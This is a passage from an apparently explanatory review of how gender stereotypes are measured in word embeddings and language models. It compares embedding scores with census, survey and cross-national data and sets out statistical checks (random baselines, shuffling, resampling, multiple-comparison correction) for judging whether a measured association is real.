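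Other comparisons found weaker agreement. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) reports a correlation of .57 for 62 British occupations, so the scores account for about 32 per cent of the variation in the share of women or men, compared with 81 per cent for a correlation of .90. In *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement*, Bommasani and Liang (2024) tested several formulas on 104 American occupations, using word2vec vectors and 2010 census figures. The formula of Caliskan and colleagues reached a rank correlation of .51. Since the occupations, vectors and word lists all changed, we can't tell which of them lowered the correlation, but .90 is at the top of the range of reported results.

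### A century of census figures

*Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* extends the comparison to the past. Garg and colleagues averaged the women's vectors to get F and the men's vectors to get M, then compared each occupation's distances from the two:

score(w) = |w − M| − |w − F|

A positive score means the word is closer to the women's average. In Google News vectors, these scores accounted for 46 per cent of the variation in the share of women in each occupation in 2015, expressed as log odds. Occupations with equal numbers of women and men scored close to zero. Scores from separate vectors for each decade from 1910 to 1990 also correlated with that decade's census figures. In every decade, a score of −.05 corresponded to an occupation with about 12 per cent women. From the 1950s on, the average score for all occupations moved towards zero as more women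 entered them.

Distances bring in a complication that plain cosine scores avoid. For a word vector of length 1,

|w − F|² = 1 + |F|² − 2 (w · F)

so the distance also depends on the length of F, which is greater when the women's words are similar to each other. In the earlier example, F had length .9 and M had length .8. "Gentle" is then 1.082 from F and 1.077 from M, and its score is −.005, slightly masculine, although its cosines favour the women's words by .08. "Brave" gets −.136. Both words have moved towards the men's side, but their order is the same.

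Such a shift hardly affects a correlation with employment within one set of vectors, but it can distort a comparison between decades, because the gendered words may become more or less similar to each other over time. Garg and colleagues found that balanced occupations scored near zero in every decade, which suggests that the shift was small with their word lists. With lists from another study, however, Bommasani and Liang found that the choice of formula made a large difference. Across twentieth-century decades, the average score had a rank correlation of .76 with the employment figures when they used a cosine version of the formula, but only .13 when they used distances. For the 104 occupations in 2010, the correlations were .63 with cosines and .55 with distances.

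Even the correlation of .76 is weaker evidence than it seems, because it rests on only ten pairs of averages, one pair for each decade. Women's share of these occupations rose over the century, so anything else that rose steadily would correlate with it, including the frequency of "she".

### What agreement with employment can show

The correlations show that the scores contain information about gender and work, but not that this information is a stereotype, because a stereotype is a belief and employment figures are facts. Vectors trained on purely accurate reports of who works as a nurse would also agree with employment figures. Caliskan and colleagues call the occupation and name associations "veridical", meaning true to the facts, and distinguish them from problematic associations about race and gender. Some later researchers have been less careful. For example, *Extracting intersectional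 stereotypes from embeddings* uses employment figures for 143 occupations as the "ground truth" for testing a measure of stereotypes.

A score that agreed perfectly with employment figures could not reflect beliefs that differ from them. Van der Wal and colleagues note that people may think of a job as a man's job even if more women do it, and that a stereotype can be strong even when one gender has only a small majority. A test of whether the score measures belief therefore has to include occupations where beliefs and employment figures differ.

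Garg and colleagues compared the scores with employment figures and with online workers' ratings of how strongly each occupation is stereotypically associated with women or men. For the occupations with both kinds of data, the ratings accounted for 66 per cent of the variation in the scores and the employment figures for 41 per cent. In a regression that included both, the ratings still predicted the scores (p < .00001), but the employment figures no longer did significantly (p > .2). Occupations that raters considered more feminine than employment would suggest also tended to have more feminine scores than employment would suggest, with a correlation of .65.

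This is much better evidence than a correlation with employment alone, but errors in the employment figures could produce the same pattern. The researchers had to match census categories to single words by hand, whereas the raters judged the word itself. If the raters knew fairly well who does each job, their ratings could measure employment more accurately than the mismatched census figures, and would predict the scores better in the regression for that reason. The .65 has the same weakness. If the census category matched to "designer" has a smaller share of women than the group of people usually called designers, both the rating and the score for "designer" will look too feminine for the census figure, even if both are correct.

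### Beliefs about people

Adjectives avoid the problem of employment because censuses don't record traits such as gentleness. Garg and colleagues used vectors from the 1970s and 1990s to score 230 adjectives, then compared the scores with ratings people gave in 1977 and 1990. The scores agreed with the ratings in both periods (p < .0002). But with 230 words, a correlation of about .24 is enough to produce such a p-value, so the p-value doesn't show that the agreement is close.

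Garg and colleagues then used adjectives to study earlier decades, for which no ratings exist. Words for intelligence, such as "logical" and "thoughtful", were at first strongly associated with men but moved towards women, especially after the 1960s. Words for physical appearance showed no significant trend. The scores of adjectives as a whole also changed more sharply between the 1960s and 1970s than at other times, which Garg and colleagues connect with the women's movement. The timing fits, but a change in the kinds of books in the corpus could produce a similar break. They describe the work as exploratory and warn against relying on the ranking of individual words. For example, the ten adjectives most associated with women in 1990 include "maternal" and "caring", but also "morbid" and "artificial".

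*When do Word Embeddings Accurately Reflect Surveys on our Beliefs about People?* (Joseph and Morgan, 2020) examines more generally which beliefs the vectors capture. In its survey, 247 Americans rated 57 kinds of people, such as "nurse", "thug" and "mother", on 17 dimensions. These included gender, age, race, goodness, strength and how closely people associate someone with institutions such as the family or medicine. For gender, respondents moved a slider between "always male" and "always female". Joseph and Morgan compared the average ratings with scores computed from 12 published sets of vectors using several word lists and formulas.

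Across all these combinations and three earlier surveys, the average correlation was .32. It depended more on the dimension than on the method. The scores matched the surveys best for associations with institutions, well for gender and badly for race. Joseph and Morgan attribute this to how important each dimension is when people label others, which they measured in a second survey. For institutions, a simpler explanation is that cosines respond strongly to topic, and whether someone makes people think of medicine is largely a matter of topic.

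Accuracy was also higher on dimensions where the average ratings were further apart (a correlation of .91). If nearly everyone on the list gets a similar rating, small errors can change their order. The good result for gender therefore depends on who is on the list. Joseph and Morgan's list includes "mother", "father", "sister", "brother", "daughter" and "son", which are gendered by definition and lie at the ends of the scale. They acknowledge that a list with strong racial associations and weak gender associations might reverse the result.

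Their comparison with altered vectors supports the same conclusion. In the vectors from which Bolukbasi and colleagues had removed the gender axis, the correlation between scores and beliefs about gender was .05 for a list of occupations but still .4 for Joseph and Morgan's list, probably because the removal had left out words like "mother".

The choice of method generally mattered little, but the choice of gendered words was an exception. The correlation fell by about .5 when Joseph and Morgan defined the gender axis with the words from the survey's slider instead of words like "he" and "she".

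The researchers also checked individual beliefs by testing whether, when respondents clearly rated one kind of person as more feminine than another, the vectors put the two in the same order. Across all dimensions, 74.9 per cent of these comparisons were right, using the best method for each dimension. Guessing would get half right. The order was almost always right for the most extreme beliefs but much less dependable for those near the middle. Most traits and emotions are nearer the middle than "nurse" or "carpenter", so good results for occupations may overstate how well the scores work for words like "afraid".

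### Readers of the same texts

Survey results and embedding scores can disagree even if both measures are perfect, because the people who answered the survey didn't write the texts. *Associations Measured = Stereotypes Conveyed?* (Müller, Freudenthaler and colleagues, 2025, *Computational Communication Research*) addressed this with an experiment. Müller and colleagues took texts and scores from an earlier study of how media implicitly stigmatise ethnic groups, and asked participants how the texts portrayed the groups. The participants' perceptions agreed with the word embedding model's estimates across the experimental conditions. Müller and colleagues conclude that such scores have semantic validity, meaning that they capture associations readers also perceive in the text.

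This experiment comes closer to testing a stereotype in a text than any comparison with employment does. But it concerned ethnic groups, and the result may not carry over to gender. The name of an ethnic group usually refers to the group or to someone as a member of it. Gendered word lists rely heavily on "she" and "he", which mostly refer to individuals whose gender is irrelevant to what is being said. Readers may not notice an association that comes from thousands of such pronouns, or regard it as a statement about women.

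### Comparing countries

If the scores measure stereotypes, they should also differ between societies in plausible ways. Napp (2023), in *Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language*, used published fastText vectors trained on Wikipedia for 82 languages and on Common Crawl, a collection of web pages, for 75. She translated the English word lists for three WEATs, which measure how strongly men are linked with career, maths and science, and women with family and the arts. She matched each language to the country whose residents contribute most to its Wikipedia, such as English to the United States and Bengali to Bangladesh.

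The stereotypes were stronger in richer and more individualistic countries. Across the two sources combined, stereotype strength had a correlation of .54 with national income per person and .67 with a standard index of individualism. When income and individualism were in the same regression, only individualism remained significant. Napp connects this with the "gender equality paradox", the finding that women and men differ more in personality and choice of occupation in countries that are richer and more equal. Stronger stereotypes could cause these differences or result from them.

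The texts could also explain the pattern, because richer countries tend to have larger Wikipedias and more web pages, which give better vectors. Noisy vectors weaken all associations, so a poorer country's stereotypes could look weak because its vectors are bad. The word lists also come from American psychology, and words such as "executive" and "salary" may fit working life in rich countries better. Few languages are spoken in only one country. Bengali is spoken in India as well as Bangladesh, and people all over the world write English. Napp got similar results when she divided languages among countries according to their contributions, which helps with the last problem but not the other two.

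In *Relating Word Embedding Gender Biases to Gender Gaps* (2019), Friedman, Schmer-Galunder and colleagues avoided translation by using only English tweets from 2018. They trained separate word2vec vectors for 99 countries and 51 American regions (the states and Washington, D.C.), then projected lists of words on topics such as government, work and threats onto a gender axis. Words about government leaned more towards women in countries where women have more political power (R² = .28). In the American regions, words such as "dangerous" and "frightening" leaned more towards women where women earn less relative to men (R² = .51).

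Four lists of random words never got above .09, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the strongest results. But the published figures are probably too high. For each comparison, the program could choose the words that worked best in a fifth of the countries, and it then tested them on all countries, including that fifth. The main table also contains 162 combinations of topics and statistics, which gives many opportunities for a striking result.

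It is less clear what the correlations mean. A country with a woman as prime minister will produce many tweets with "she" near "minister", which again reflects who holds office. For threat words, Friedman and colleagues suggest that men assert dominance where they feel their masculinity is under threat. But a tweet that calls a woman dangerous has much the same effect on the vectors as one about a danger to women. The study also used only English tweets, and in many countries people who tweet in English are an unusual group. The number of tweets per country ranged from 98,000 for Mauritius to 10 million, the cap the researchers set for large countries.

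The two studies are hard to reconcile. Napp found career words more strongly on the men's side in richer countries, while Friedman and colleagues found workplace words more on the women's side in countries where women hold more professional and technical jobs (R² = .27). The studies used different words, languages and kinds of text, and any of these differences could explain the contrast. Comparing the same kind of text in every country can reduce the problem, as *Sexist textbooks* does with 1,255 schoolbooks from 34 countries. It also uses sentence counts alongside word embeddings, but these counts contain errors too. For example, "he went to the doctor" counts as evidence of a male doctor.

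Smaller regions don't solve the problem of confounding either, as van Loon and colleagues' study of name frequency on Twitter showed.

### Eight criteria for a trustworthy score

Bommasani and Liang wanted to replace such scattered evidence with a standard set of tests. They define bias as the distance between the associations in a text or model and a reference that the researcher must state. For word embeddings, they turn a word's average similarity to each gender into shares that add up to 1:

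women's share = similarity to women / (similarity to women + similarity to men)

In GloVe vectors, "nurse" had a women's share of .61, so it leans towards women by .11 relative to an equal split. If 90 per cent of nurses are women and we use employment as the reference, the same word leans towards men by .29. The definition makes the disagreement about facts and stereotypes explicit. But a share calculated from cosines is not a percentage of people, so the .29 has no clear meaning. Dividing cosines also exaggerates differences between small ones, as it did in Li and colleagues' scores for Chinese words.

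They then tested this score, along with versions for plain text and for contextual embeddings, against eight criteria from the social sciences:

| Criterion | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| face validity | scores for eight occupations | matched American stereotypes, except for "librarian" in Wikipedia |
| content validity | comparison of the formula with the definition of bias | passed |
| convergent validity | automatic counts against people's judgements of the same texts | rank correlations of .73 to .90 |
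| predictive validity | comparison with employment | rank correlations of .83 across decades and .42 for 2010 |
| hypothesis validity | use in research, for example on methods for removing bias | seven of eight methods failed to reduce the score |
| consequential validity | effects of using the measure | a benchmark for language models adopted it |
| agreement between annotators | five researchers judged 40 passages | kappa of .79 |
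| sensitivity | shorter word lists and other formulas | rank correlations of at least .79 with the original results |

The tests can expose a bad formula. One earlier measure adds a word's similarities to women and men instead of subtracting them, so it can't distinguish a feminine word from a masculine one. It failed on content validity, and across the decades it correlated with employment at −.65. Two measures based on principal components correlated at only about .05 with employment in 2010. All the measures used the same word lists, so the formulas must be responsible for these poor results.

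The results are more mixed as evidence for the new score. Its correlation with the 2010 figures was .42, lower than the .63 for the simple cosine version of Garg and colleagues' score. Testing convergent validity normally requires comparing a score with another trusted measure of the same thing. Bommasani and Liang found none, so they compared two ways of scoring text and left the embedding score out of this test. The comparison covered only eight occupations, including "businessman" and "businesswoman".

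Most American librarians are women, but the word "librarian" leaned towards men in Wikipedia. Bommasani and Liang accept this result because the librarians Wikipedia covers mostly held high office, such as Librarian of Congress, and were historically men. They are probably right, in which case the score describes the corpus correctly. But if a match with the stereotype counts as success and a mismatch can be explained away, almost no result would count against the score. Unlike the other comparisons, this example also distinguishes the people described in the text from what Americans believe about librarians, and the score followed the people in the text.

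### The missing discriminant tests

Optimists can point out that the scores agree with employment, names, ratings of adjectives, surveys and readers' impressions. Random noise would not agree with so many different things. Londa Schiebinger, a historian who worked with Garg, told Stanford News (2018) that the method gives scholars who study how stereotypes develop "a new level of evidence".

These correlations leave the interpretation open to doubt, because facts about who does what, shared topics and word frequency can also produce them. Only a discriminant test can rule out such causes, and none of the eight criteria is one. Researchers who looked for unwanted influences often found them, such as name frequency on Twitter and grammatical gender in German and Spanish. Durrheim and colleagues describe another possible case. A prominent theory predicts that stereotypes of warmth and competence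 are unrelated or opposed, so that people see some groups as kind but incapable. In word embeddings, however, groups that scored high on one tended to score high on the other. Durrheim and colleagues take this as a sign that vectors capture implicit associations, since reaction-time tests gave the same result. But "friendly" and "smart" are both compliments, so both scores may partly measure how positively texts describe a group. This overlap would also make it hard to detect a stereotype of women as warm but less competent.

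Van der Wal and colleagues recommend the multitrait-multimethod matrix, which psychologists have used since the 1950s. Two scores can agree because they measure the same thing or because they come from similar methods. To separate these causes, researchers measure several constructs with several methods and compare all the correlations. Scores for the same stereotype from two different methods should agree more than scores for two different stereotypes from the same method.

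Napp's correlations allow a rough version of this check, with Wikipedia and Common Crawl in place of two methods:

| Stereotype | Same stereotype, Wikipedia against Common Crawl | Against the other two stereotypes, within Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| career and family | .66 | .52 and .51 |
| maths and liberal arts | .49 | .52 and .75 |
| science and arts | .42 | .51 and .75 |

Only the career score agrees better with the score for the same stereotype from the other source than with the scores for other stereotypes from its own source. Across languages, the maths score from Wikipedia correlates more strongly with the science score from Wikipedia than with the maths score from Common Crawl. This is partly expected, because maths and science are closely related and a society may hold all three stereotypes strongly or weakly. Napp interprets the correlations within Wikipedia this way. But the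 maths score also correlates slightly more strongly with the career score from the same source than with the maths score from the other source. Something common to all scores from one language's Wikipedia, such as its size or the quality of its vectors, would also make those scores correlate.

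## Which checks show that a measured stereotype is real?

Agreement with outside data can't rule out causes such as word frequency or topic, so researchers have to test for each cause separately. They have no agreed procedure for these tests. Bommasani and Liang note in *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement* that there is no standard for what evidence a bias measure needs.

In one invented example, 70 action verbs, such as "push" and "build", have an average gender association score of −.040, which suggests that action verbs lie closer to men's words. In another, 40 caregiving traits, such as "nurturing" and "tender", average +.050.

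### Checks on the word lists

Someone who tries ten lists of action verbs and reports only the most masculine one can find a stereotype even when the scores differ only by chance. To rule this out, researchers can write down the gendered words, the lexicon, the formula and the expected direction before they calculate any scores, and file this plan publicly, as Bailey and colleagues did before their GloVe analysis. If the result depends on a change made after seeing the scores, the check fails and the result needs a new test on other texts, even though the change may be sensible. Researchers with only one corpus can develop the lists on half of the documents and test them on the other half.

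A word list can be flawed even if it was fixed in advance. Antoniak and Mimno recommend tracing where each list comes from, defining the concept it represents, and publishing every word with the reasons for including it.

The next step is to remove words that refer to gender by definition, as Gonen and Goldberg did before measuring bias. Suppose the caregiving list had 42 traits and averaged +.060. If two of them, "motherly" and "maternal", scored +.26 each, removing them lowers the average to +.050. The claim would have failed if the average had fallen to about zero.

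The removed words can still test the method, because we know how they should score. If "motherly" doesn't score as feminine and "fatherly" as masculine, no other score from the same set-up can be trusted. A method that passes can still be too noisy to detect a difference of .01 between two groups of verbs, because the difference between "motherly" and "fatherly" is much larger.

### Matched random lists

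A score of −.040 means little without other words' scores for comparison. The researcher therefore replaces each of the 70 action verbs with a random verb of about the same frequency, excluding gendered words and the action verbs themselves, and averages the replacements' scores. Repeating this 1,000 times gives the range of average scores for lists of ordinary verbs in these vectors. Comparing the lexicon's score with this range removes any offset that the whole vocabulary shares and most of the effect of frequency. A lexicon fails the check if more than about 5 per cent of the random lists score at least as far from the mean of all the random lists as the lexicon does.

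Suppose the random lists average −.032, with a standard deviation of .006 (also invented). The action verbs are only .008 further towards men, or 1.3 standard deviations, and about 18 per cent of random lists would be at least that far from the average in either direction. The claim fails this check, because the average random list of similarly frequent verbs already scores four-fifths as much as the action verbs. This doesn't prove that action verbs have no association of their own, since the result is compatible with one anywhere from about −.020 to +.004.

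Suppose random adjectives average −.005 with a standard deviation of .008. The caregiving traits are .055 above that average, or almost seven standard deviations, so they pass this check.

Random adjectives include words like "wooden" and "quarterly", which rarely describe people. If words for women are closer to all human traits, caregiving traits will score higher than these adjectives even if the embedding doesn't link women specifically to care. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak used a separate control list of words about human life for a similar reason. Comparing caregiving traits with other traits of similar frequency is a better test of a claim about care.

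Random lists also vary less than real lexicons do. Caregiving traits have similar meanings and therefore similar vectors, so an accident that affects one of them tends to affect the others. If single words have a standard deviation of σ and any two words in a list of n have an average correlation of r, the standard deviation of the list's average is

σ × √[(1 + (n − 1) × r) / n]

With σ = .05 and n = 40, the standard deviation of the mean is .008 for unrelated words (r = 0) but .0175 for words with a correlation of only .1. Using the larger value puts the caregiving traits 3.1 standard deviations above the baseline instead of almost seven. They still pass, but many published differences would not pass after the same adjustment.

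The baseline is stricter if each random list is built from related words. In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno made artificial lists by picking a random word and adding its four nearest neighbours of the same part of speech. Some pairs of lists, such as one of places ("shop", "restaurant") and one of sports, separated almost perfectly along the direction meant to distinguish them, so clean separation can occur between arbitrarily chosen topics.

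Drawing the baseline at random is safer than choosing it by hand. The neutral words that Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak selected include "billy", which is also a man's name, and "forceful", which Bailey and colleagues list as a masculine trait. A random draw can include such words too, but over 1,000 draws they have little influence.

### Breaking the link with gender

The division into women's and men's words also needs a test. The researcher pools the words, splits them at random into two new lists and recalculates the score, preferably thousands of times. If many random splits give a score as large as the real one, the difference may have nothing to do with gender. Swapping the two original lists is a quick test of the program, since it must reverse the sign of every score and change nothing else.

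This test is weak when the word lists are short. Valentini and colleagues applied it to occupations with eight words for each gender. After they corrected for the number of occupations, only the two most feminine occupations had scores significantly different from zero, although a test based on word counts found significant differences for most of them. A stereotype that fails the test with eight words per list may therefore still be real. A frequency artefact can also pass if the men's words are mostly more common than the women's, because randomly dividing the words between the lists breaks up that difference too.

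Researchers can test directly for frequency effects by training new vectors on several shuffled copies of the corpus and averaging the lexicon's scores, as Valentini and colleagues did with Wikipedia. A desktop computer is enough for this; with four processor cores, they needed about two hours for each pass of skip-gram through 1.7 billion words.

If the action verbs score −.030 in the shuffled corpus (an invented figure), three-quarters of their original score arises without any meaningful contexts. The comparison with matched random verbs can't rule out that texts associate all verbs with men, because both groups would then have the same association. Shuffling removes any such association, so most of the lean towards men must come from frequency, and the broader claim about all verbs fails too.

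Shuffling the whole text can exaggerate the effect of frequency, so a milder version shuffles only the gendered words and leaves the rest of each sentence intact. It randomly redistributes "he" and "she" among the positions they occupied, and does the same for "man" and "woman" and the other pairs. "He" is still more common than "she", but both now have the same mix of contexts, so any gender association that remains comes from frequency or chance.

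### Repeating the measurement

A claim about caregiving shouldn't depend on 40 particular traits or on the pronouns "she" and "he". The researcher repeats the measurement with a second lexicon from another source and with a different kind of gendered words, such as nouns instead of pronouns. Each combination of lexicon and gendered words needs its own random lists, because new gendered words also change the scores of ordinary words. The claim fails if the difference from the random lists disappears or changes sign. If the difference appears only with pronouns, a narrower claim about how the texts describe individual women and men may still be justified.

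Randomly dividing the original gendered words can't replace this step because, as Antoniak and Mimno point out, such tests don't account for words outside the chosen lists. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025) describes one way to create additional lists, in which language models generate gendered words and people validate them. People need to check the words because a model prompted for words for women may produce stereotypes like "nurse" along with words that are female by definition, like "aunt".

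The next step is to retrain the vectors, first with new random seeds to rule out an accident of training, and then on resampled documents to rule out a result that depends on a few documents. Du and colleagues found that accidents of training are a small problem for common words, and dependence on a few documents is often the bigger risk. *Evaluating the Stability of Embedding-based Word Similarities* (Antoniak and Mimno, 2018) compared both kinds of variation by training 50 models for each setting on court opinions, newspaper articles and Reddit posts. The presence or absence of particular documents consistently made cosines more variable.

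In opinions from an American appeals court, the words closest to "pregnancy" included "viability" and "abortion" in one sample and "incarceration" and "visit" in another. No word was among the ten closest in all seven samples that Antoniak and Mimno list. Depending on the sample, a researcher who trained only one model might conclude that judges associate pregnancy with abortion or with prison visits.

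Whole documents are the right unit to resample. A sample of the same size as the corpus, drawn with replacement, leaves out about 37 per cent of the documents. If one novel about a nurse accounts for the caregiving result, the score will be much lower in the samples without it. Resampling single sentences hides this dependence on one novel, because some of its sentences will be in every sample. For each model, the researcher subtracts the average score of the random lists from the lexicon score, which cancels any shift that affects both. The claim fails if the middle 95 per cent of these differences includes zero.

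Resampling can still miss uncertainty about rare words. A word that appears once in each of many documents, always in a similar sentence, will have similar co-occurrence counts in every sample, even if it has few of them. Vallebueno, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Uncertainty in Word Embeddings*, developed a method for GloVe that addresses this. If the vectors of neighbouring words are held fixed, a word's GloVe vector is the solution to a weighted regression that predicts the logarithms of its co-occurrence counts. The method uses the size of the prediction errors and the number of counts to estimate how precisely the data determine the vector.

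When Vallebueno and colleagues applied this method to twentieth-century American texts, the association of men with career and women with family had a larger WEAT effect size than the associations of men with maths and with science. The difference was significant for maths (p < .001) but not for science (p = .11), so the results did not justify ranking the three stereotypes. The method works only for words that have more distinct neighbours than their vectors have numbers. In a collection of *New York Times* articles, 36 per cent of words met this condition with 300 numbers per vector, and 96 per cent did with 50.

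### Going back to the text

Word counts can show whether an association is in the sentences or only in the vectors. For each caregiving trait, the researcher calculates a PMI score and its confidence interval. The score compares how often the trait occurs near women's words and near men's words. If most traits occur often enough to test and still show no difference, the claim that the texts directly link care with women fails. An indirect association remains possible, but the researcher must show which shared neighbours produce it. If the counts are too low, the check is inconclusive.

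Counts can also be used to estimate how precise each PMI score is. When Valentini and colleagues gave more weight to occupations with more precise scores, the correlation between the scores and women's share of employment rose from .69 to .79. For names, the same weighting lowered the correlation slightly, from .78 to .75.

Word counts and vectors don't show whether a word like "caring" describes the woman in a sentence, so someone has to read the sentences. In a practical design, two people who don't know the scores classify 50 random sentences for each of the words with the strongest associations, and some for other words in the lexicon. They note whether the trait word refers to the woman, whether it is negated, and whether it is used in another sense. If "tender" mostly describes meat in recipes that women wrote, its score is not evidence about character. The claim of a stereotype fails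 if it depends on words whose sentences mostly don't attribute the trait to women.

### Correcting for many comparisons

A researcher who tests 20 lexicons at the usual threshold of .05 has a 64 per cent chance of at least one false positive if none has a real association and the tests are independent. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which Valentini and colleagues used for their occupations, limits the expected share of false positives among the reported results. The researcher sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

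p in position k ≤ (k / m) × .05

That result and all those before it count as significant. For four emotions with invented p-values of .004, .020, .030 and .200, the limits are .0125, .025, .0375 and .05, so the first three are significant. The number m has to cover every lexicon the researcher tested, even those left out of the final report.

This also affects how many random lists the researcher needs. With 1,000 lists, the smallest possible p-value is about .001. If the researcher tests 100 lexicons and only one has a real association, that one needs a p-value of .0005 or less, so 1,000 lists are too few.

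### Colours, with nuns and priests as anchors

Jonauskaite, Sutton and colleagues (2021), in *English colour terms carry gender and valence biases*, tested whether texts associate pink with women and blue and red with men. They used published GloVe vectors trained on six billion words of Wikipedia and news text. To check the method, they also scored "nun" and "priest" for gender and "happy" and "sad" for positive or negative associations. As a baseline, they used the 100,000 most frequent words and called a score extreme if it was among the lowest or highest 5 per cent. Their scores are positive for masculine words, so the signs here are reversed:

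| Word | Gender association score | Share of words that are more feminine |
|---|---|---|
| nun | +.159 | 1.2% |
| pink | +.140 | 1.8% |
| sad | +.065 | 11.2% |
| purple | +.039 | 20.6% |
| happy | −.009 | 48.6% |
| blue | −.027 | 60.1% |
| red | −.091 | 90.8% |
| priest | −.142 | 98.5% |

All four anchor words came out as expected. Among the 11 colours, only pink had an extreme gender score. "Happy" shows why the baseline is necessary. It was closer to both the men's words and the women's words than 99 per cent of the vocabulary was, yet its gender score was near the median. A study that compared "happy" only with men's words could have reported a strong association with men.

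The baseline didn't match the colours in frequency, which may have affected the results. Valentini and colleagues found that very common words lean towards men in the same GloVe vectors. Seven colours, including "white", "black" and "red", leaned towards men. The four that leaned towards women, "pink", "purple", "grey" and "orange", are probably rarer in this kind of text. However, frequency can't easily explain the result for "pink", because "pink" scored about .10 higher than "purple" and "grey".

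The threshold is also lenient, since about one of 11 random words would be extreme by chance. Pink is more convincing because Jonauskaite and colleagues had a specific reason to expect it, but correcting for their three gender predictions would still raise its p-value to about .05 (3 × .018). However, the baseline includes women's names and words like "actress", which makes it unusually hard for a colour to rank among the most feminine words.

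The results agreed only partly with earlier studies of what people think about colours. As in those studies, pink was feminine, and pink and blue were positive. But blue and red were not clearly masculine, and brown was positive, although people often associate it with disgust and boredom. Jonauskaite and colleagues suggest this is because writers mention brown in connection with coffee and chocolate. The surname Brown is another possible explanation, because these vectors don't distinguish capital letters. It would also explain why "brown" was closer to the men's words than any other colour was. Reading a sample of sentences containing "brown" would show which explanation is right.

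### Textbooks, with three methods

In *Sexist textbooks*, Crawfurd, Saintis-Miller and Todd (2024) compared word embeddings with two methods that don't use vectors. Their corpus contained 37.2 million words from 1,255 English-language schoolbooks in 34 countries. They trained word2vec vectors on all the books together and used 68 female and 68 male words to calculate gender association scores for 50 words about achievement, appearance, home and work. For the first comparison method, they counted how often occupations appeared in the same sentence as female or male words. For the second, they used a program that analyses grammar to find the adjectives and verbs linked to each gender.

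The methods mostly gave similar results. All the home and appearance words were closer to the women's words, and almost all the work and achievement words were closer to the men's. "Powerful" was among the three most masculine words in the vectors and also among the adjectives that most often described men. "Wedding" was among the most feminine words in the vectors, and "married" was among the adjectives that most often described women. Some of the sentences also support the result; for example, one home economics book from Pakistan discusses how pupils can help their mothers with housework.

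But the methods agree only on general patterns, since the counts covered occupations and the vectors covered themes. Crawfurd and colleagues don't report a correlation between the methods. Some results also don't fit the stereotype. Women's words were the subject rather than the object in 70.9 per cent of cases and men's words in 70.3 per cent, so the grammar doesn't show women as more passive. The description of women as more passive depends on ratings of the verbs and adjectives, which differed by only .04 standard deviations for activity and .08 for dominance. Except in South Asia, the occupations that appeared with women's words were slightly more often professional or managerial than those that appeared with men's.

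The counts need a correction for how often each gender appears. The books contain 178,142 men's words and 82,113 women's words, so an occupation with no gender association would still appear with men's words about 68 per cent of the time. We would therefore expect most occupations to appear more often with men, as 18 of the 20 most common did. A hypothetical occupation that appears 150 times with men's words and 100 times with women's words looks masculine, but its rate per woman's word is about 1.4 times its rate per man's word. A PMI score would make this correction. Crawfurd and colleagues also counted "salesman" as a man who is a salesperson, so "salesperson" ranked among the most male occupations partly by definition.

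For the vectors, the model was retrained on 50 samples of individual sentences rather than whole books. One long home economics book would therefore influence all 50 models, so the margins of error are probably too narrow. The masculine scores for work words are also uncertain, because there were no random word lists for comparison and common words may lean towards men in these vectors, where men's words are twice as frequent. The contrast between home and work is more reliable, since frequency would have to affect the two groups very differently to produce opposite signs.

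### What remains uncertain after every check

If the caregiving traits pass all the checks, they are more strongly associated with women in the texts than comparable traits are, and the result doesn't depend on one word list, one training run or a few documents. The checks don't show why. The writers may believe women are naturally caring, or they may have described many mothers and nurses accurately. Reading the sentences can show that the women in them are caring, but it usually can't show whether the writer thinks women in general are.

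The result also applies only to the collection. If a library digitised mainly novels by men, resampling can't correct for that.

### When only the vectors are available

Researchers who download published vectors often can't get the training texts. They can still fix their word lists in advance, test words with a known answer, remove explicitly gendered words, reshuffle the gendered words, try other lists and correct for multiple comparisons. They can also use matched random lists, but the matching is less exact because, as Valentini and colleagues note, published vectors come with frequency ranks at best, not counts. A rank also doesn't show how often "tender" was an adjective rather than a noun.

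Researchers who have only the published vectors can't shuffle the corpus, retrain on resampled documents, calculate PMI scores or read the original sentences. The GloVe method for measuring uncertainty also needs the table of co-occurrence counts, unless someone has published the results, as Vallebueno and colleagues did for common words in their historical corpus. Comparing other published vectors can partly replace retraining, but a disagreement between two sets could come from the texts, the method or the settings. A researcher who finds that caregiving traits are associated with women in the Google News vectors can show that the result is unusual for adjectives of that frequency, but not whether it comes from thousands of articles or from one long-running series about nurses.

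## Does the method work on current language models?

The Google News embeddings give each word a single vector, but a current language model can give "tender" one vector in a recipe and another in a description of a nurse. Researchers can still compute the gender association score from these vectors, but they first have to decide which of a word's many vectors to use. They also need to know whether the score is related to the model's answers, which matter more to most users than its vectors do.

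### One word, many vectors

Researchers can get a word's vector by giving the model the word alone, putting it in a neutral template such as "This is tender", or collecting real sentences that contain it. In a real sentence like "She was afraid of the dark", the model mixes information about "she" into the vector for "afraid". If the frightened people in a collection are mostly women, "afraid" will probably get a feminine score, which is useful for studying the collection. A template gives every word the same context and comes closer to the model's default association, but the template's own words also affect the vector.

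The model processes text in layers, and each layer computes a new vector for every piece of text. The smaller standard version of BERT has 12 layers. Models also split rare words into several pieces, each with its own vector. Researchers can average these vectors, a form of pooling, or use the vector of a special marker at the start of the text. Two studies can therefore apply the same formula to the same words in the same model and get different scores.

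The first adaptations of WEAT differed in the sentences they used and the vectors they compared. May, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, put each word into simple templates and compared vectors for whole sentences. Their results were mixed, and some changed in ways that made them doubt the test's assumptions. Tan and Celis (2019) proposed using only the vector of the word of interest, because the rest of the sentence can hide an association. Guo and Caliskan (2021), in *Detecting Emergent Intersectional Biases*, drew random Reddit sentences for every word, ran WEAT thousands of times and combined the effect sizes as if each came from a separate study. Unlike a single template, this method shows how much the result varies with the sentences.

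Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026), in *Is She Even Relevant?*, tested whether a word's vector changes when the sentence specifies a gender, using a Dutch BERT model that they trained themselves. They first found the direction that best separated the vectors of female and male words in real sentences. They then took occupation words from short templates, such as the Dutch for "She is a plumber", projected their vectors onto this direction, and checked whether each fell on the same side as the pronoun. The vectors did this far more often when the pronoun matched the occupation's stereotype. Job titles that can refer to either sex usually stayed on the male side, even after "she".

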